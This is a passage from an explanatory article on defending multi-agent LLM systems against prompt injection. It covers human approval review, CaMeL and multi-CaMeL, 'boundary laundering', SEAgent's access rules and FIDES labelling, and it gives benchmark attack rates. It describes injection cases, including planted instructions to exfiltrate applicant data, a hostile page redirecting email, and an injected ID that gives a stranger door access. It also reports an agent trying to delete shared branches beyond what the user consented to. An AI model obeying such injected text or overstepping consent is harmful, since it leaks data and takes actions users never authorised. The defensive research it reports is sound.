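### Where human review helps most

A classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own computer. A user who carefully reads the agent's request for approval will recognise the mistake immediately. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier similarly misjudged what the user had consented to.

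Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Switching to auto mode could reduce security for users who check every action properly, but it probably improves security a lot for those who approve everything by habit.

An automated reviewer also has the advantage of not having to complete the task itself. OpenAI explains that Codex's main agent is under pressure to finish the task, and so may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. In Auto-review, a second agent decides only whether an action should be allowed outside the sandbox. The person who assigned the task also wants it finished, and may feel some of the same pressure when an approval prompt interrupts the work.

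It therefore makes sense to save people's attention for a few consequential decisions. OpenAI describes a similar aim in its own use of Codex, which is to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions and to make higher-risk ones explicit. In a multi-agent system, the delegated task is a good candidate for human review because one task may lead to dozens of actions. Maya could read a one-sentence task and notice that she never asked for a new add-on, whereas the subagent's later requests to install and configure it might all look routine. She can do this only if the product shows her the task before the subagent starts, but the task is encrypted in the Responses API.

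## Research designs that track where data came from

Classifiers and human reviewers can miss an attack because they must recognise that an action is wrong. Some researchers have instead designed systems that stay within fixed limits even if a model follows every instruction on a hostile web page. In these designs, software outside the model records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide what the data may influence.

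These designs also allow security proofs, which can cover every attack of a given kind as long as their assumptions hold. A low attack success rate describes only the attacks that somebody tried. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a benchmark can't show that no attack succeeds.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a planning model that never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads it but has no tools.

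Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague, Ravi, at an address the user supplies. The planning model turns the request into a short Python program that fetches the page, has the quarantined model summarise it, and emails the summary to Ravi. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores the page's text in a variable that the planning model can refer to by name but can't read. If the page contains an instruction to email a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only produce text, so the program still sends just one email, to Ravi.

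Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, say an agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls always follow a plan based only on trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new branch.

A fixed plan doesn't control what goes into each call, so CaMeL's interpreter also labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still cause private data to be sent in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from.

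### How an instruction gets past protected agents

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system isn't secure when every agent in it runs CaMeL separately.

Their system had an orchestrator, a subagent that could query a database, and a subagent that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to send the data to an outside address.

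The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans because neither planning model read the database records. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the task for the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole task as a request from its user and wrote a plan that included an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Text can gain authority in the same way when an ordinary orchestrator paraphrases a web page.

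They also prove that the problem exists in any tree of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, assuming that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. An agent that receives the data can put it in a subagent's task. If the agent has no subagent, it can return the data to its parent, which can include it in a follow-up task. The proof shows that for each such system there is some request that will expose it, but not how often this would happen in practice.

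### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each handoff into a message and a set of variables. The subagent's planning model reads the message. It receives only the names of the variables, and its program can pass their values to tools or to the quarantined model. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- The message can't depend on the output of any tool.
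- Each variable keeps its labels when it passes to another agent.

The planning model writes the task without reading the page, which avoids the problem of labelling an ordinary orchestrator's paraphrases. The labels also identify the original source of the data, while the signed messages in Paul and Nandy's experiment identified only the agents that contributed.

Suppose three agents now handle the request to email Ravi. The orchestrator can use a web agent, which only fetches pages, and an email agent, which only sends email. The orchestrator's planning model writes its program and both tasks before any agent opens the page. The table shows what happens to each piece of data.

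| Data | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it | How it travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the summary to the recipient" | Orchestrator's plan | Yes | Anyone | To the email agent, in the message |
| Ravi's address | User's request | Yes | User and colleagues | To the email agent, as a variable |
| Text of the page | Public web page | No | Anyone | From the web agent to the orchestrator, as a returned value |
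| Summary | Quarantined model, from the page | No | Anyone | To the email agent, as a variable |

The email agent's planning model reads only the user's message and writes a program that sends one email. Suppose the company's policy allows an email if the address came from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to read everything used to write the body. Ravi's address came from the user and the page is public, so the interpreter allows the call. It would block an email to an address that came from the page.

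The labels also protect private data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains a common rule for combining them, which lets people read a result only if they may read every source. If the summary also used a sales report that only the user and Mei may read, only those two could read the summary, even though everyone may read its other sources. Ravi could not, so the policy would block the email or ask the user.

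### How well multi-CaMeL worked

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of workplace, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, keeps the 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals but divides the tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
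|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from running CaMeL on each agent. About nine of the 4,745 attacks still succeeded with that setup, all through boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. Nine attacks are too few to establish much, so the better argument for multi-CaMeL is that its interpreter blocks the route they used. But the interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, when untrusted data decides whether the program changes a value, the interpreter may label that value as trusted.

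The attacks also came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero without CaMeL may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones. They ran every test without data policies, so the results measure how well the fixed plans worked but not how well the checks on labels did.

Because AgentDojo and MultiAgentDojo use the same tasks and tools, they could supply the comparison between single-agent and multi-agent systems that earlier experiments lack. So far, Peters-Gill and colleagues have compared the two only on ordinary tasks, where success averaged 71.0% with one agent and 71.7% with several. They report attack rates only for the multi-agent version.

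Multi-CaMeL reduced task success by about 25 percentage points in total on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four subagents. Using CaMeL on each agent accounted for 21.6 points of that loss, and multi-CaMeL added another 3.2, which is the headline figure. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the total loss was about 14 points.

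Many failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had any results. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in the data can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. In several tasks, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The orchestrator's program then continued as if the data were correct.

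### A formal definition of privilege escalation

Other designs check the path that information takes while letting agents plan as they go. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such design, SEAgent. The paper starts by defining privilege escalation in terms of what the user's request requires.

Let *T_q* be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a request *q*. An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including its contents. Privilege escalation occurs if, at some step *Sᵢ*, an agent *a* takes an action *τ* that isn't in this set:

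∃ Sᵢ, a, τ ∈ Tₐ : τ ∉ T_q

Here *Tₐ* is the set of actions the agent takes at that step. For the email to Ravi, *T_q* contains the fetch, the messages between agents and one email. A second email would be privilege escalation even if the agent had permission to send it, so the definition covers confused deputies.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, nobody has a complete list of the necessary actions in advance. SEAgent therefore approximates the definition with mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules applies to every agent, whatever the agent decides.

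### How SEAgent makes a decision

Someone first has to label each part of the system. A tool gets five labels:

- **Object:** whether it works on local files, external services or physical devices
- **Action:** whether it reads, writes or executes
- **Sensitivity:** how much harm it could do (low, moderate or high)
- **Integrity:** whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- **Privacy:** whether its output is general or personal

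A database gets labels for integrity and privacy. An agent gets only an integrity label, which depends on whether the agent comes from a verified source.

As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph in which arrows show information passing between users, agents, tools and databases. Each rule specifies a path through this graph, the labels it applies to, and whether to allow, deny or ask the user. Before a tool call, SEAgent checks the rules from most to least specific and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call, even if the call is harmful.

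SEAgent would probably treat the email to Ravi differently from multi-CaMeL. One of its sample rules denies any path from unfiltered external content to a write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity. Under Ji and colleagues' criteria, a web page counts as unfiltered and sending email counts as moderately sensitive, so the rule appears to block this harmless request. The company could add a more specific rule allowing email to its own addresses.

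The path also has to match the rule. In the published algorithm, a wildcard in a rule seems to stand for exactly one step. The sample rule would then match when a single agent reads the page and sends the email, but not when the page's content passes through three agents. Ji and colleagues intend wildcards to cover indirect paths, so their software may handle longer paths.

### SEAgent's test results

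On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, they succeeded against the unprotected agent about 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and never against SEAgent.

These figures are for single agents. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they relied on a case study in which a malicious web-browsing agent asked a trusted agent to unlock the user's front door. SEAgent blocked the call because the browsing agent had an unfiltered label and the lock was highly sensitive. The case study shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't measure how often it would.

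SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was mixed. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, it made more correct tool calls than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or with three or more, but fewer on tasks with two (71% compared with 79%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which involved reading Wikipedia and then trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues didn't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks SEAgent could complete, which would have been a harder test of its rules.

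In a separate multi-agent test, Ji and colleagues ran SEAgent without its labels or rule enforcement, so the test mainly measured SEAgent's memory management. SEAgent matched or exceeded the success of an unprotected system while using about a third fewer tokens.

### The work of writing policies

All these designs need people to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares many such systems and lists what each relies on, including accurate labels and rules that match the company's intent. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, for example, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes on its labels, and write or choose a policy.

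Models can do some of this labeling. In Ji and colleagues' test with 80 tools, labels from OpenAI's o1 mostly agreed with people's, but agreement was weakest on sensitivity. The model rated a tool for opening web pages as low in sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead to phishing. Such a mistake could make a rule fail to match, so Ji and colleagues recommend human review.

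Dongol proposes a security standard that doesn't require a separate policy on what data each task may release. It compares an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never follows untrusted instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the imaginary one. Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses access to every tool an injection could call as soon as it reads untrusted content. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes only one tool call.

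This rule would stop the agent from emailing Ravi after it reads the page. Requiring the user's approval would keep email available, but Dongol shows that if the user approves the next email in general, an injected email can use that approval. Approval of the exact message and recipient lets an injected email go out only if it is identical. Dongol's proofs don't cover multi-agent systems or agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as in most built-in orchestration.

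### Supporting flexible plans

Zhou and Zhang note that an agent often receives authority before its plan is complete, because it may discover what it needs only after examining some results. This is a particular problem for built-in orchestration. An orchestrator investigating a software failure can't plan a subagent for each suspicious log before it has read any logs.

Designs that label data without fixing a plan are more flexible, but the labels tend to spread. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) developed at Microsoft, tracks whether data is trusted and how private it is. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), once an untrusted document enters an agent's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the document. The agent may then be unable to use important tools, even for steps unrelated to the document.

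Delegation can help with this. In *APPA* (2026), an agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted material. The restrictions apply to the copy, not the original agent, and the copy can return only an answer in a fixed format. Across 1,320 protected runs, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks.

### Misleading content in an allowed answer

None of these designs can ensure that a web page is accurate. If the page gives a false price, the quarantined model will probably repeat it in the summary, and the policy will allow the email to Ravi. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the body of that email, though not the recipient. If Ravi has an agent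 that reads his email, it normally won't receive the labels with the message.

False data can also cause a harmful action. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL on a smart-home system. The owner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message led the system to use a different ID, so CaMeL followed its plan correctly and gave a stranger access. A policy against using IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's request.

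An attacker can also exploit a choice within an agent's plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it with fake buttons on a screen, which lead the agent down a harmful path that its plan already allowed.

Restricting the form of an answer limits the damage a hostile file can do. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model reads each file and can report only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file could be wrongly included, but it couldn't pass on an instruction. This works for simple questions but not for summaries, which have to be free text.

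### Use in products

Microsoft has come closest to putting such a design into built-in orchestration. In June 2026, it described experimental support for FIDES in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent with its own harness. Users have to turn the feature on, and it enforces policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's own MCP server. Microsoft describes labels within one agent's context but doesn't mention passing them to subagents. It also offers experimental FIDES support in Agent Framework, but that is for customers who build their own agents.

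Google says CaMeL partly inspired a safeguard in Chrome called the User Alignment Critic. This is a separate Gemini model that checks the main model's planned actions, so it still depends on a model's judgement.

The labels in OpenAI's and Anthropic's multi-agent guides identify a message's sender, not the original sources of its content. Anthropic's dynamic workflows resemble CaMeL in that a model writes a program that passes results between agents. But the model can write that program after reading untrusted text, whereas CaMeL's planning model never reads any.

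Multi-CaMeL would also need more work to fit these products. It covers trees in which each agent communicates only with its parent and children. Teammates in Claude Code can message each other directly, and both companies let an orchestrator give a new task to a subagent whose context still contains what it read earlier. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct messages between agents to future research.
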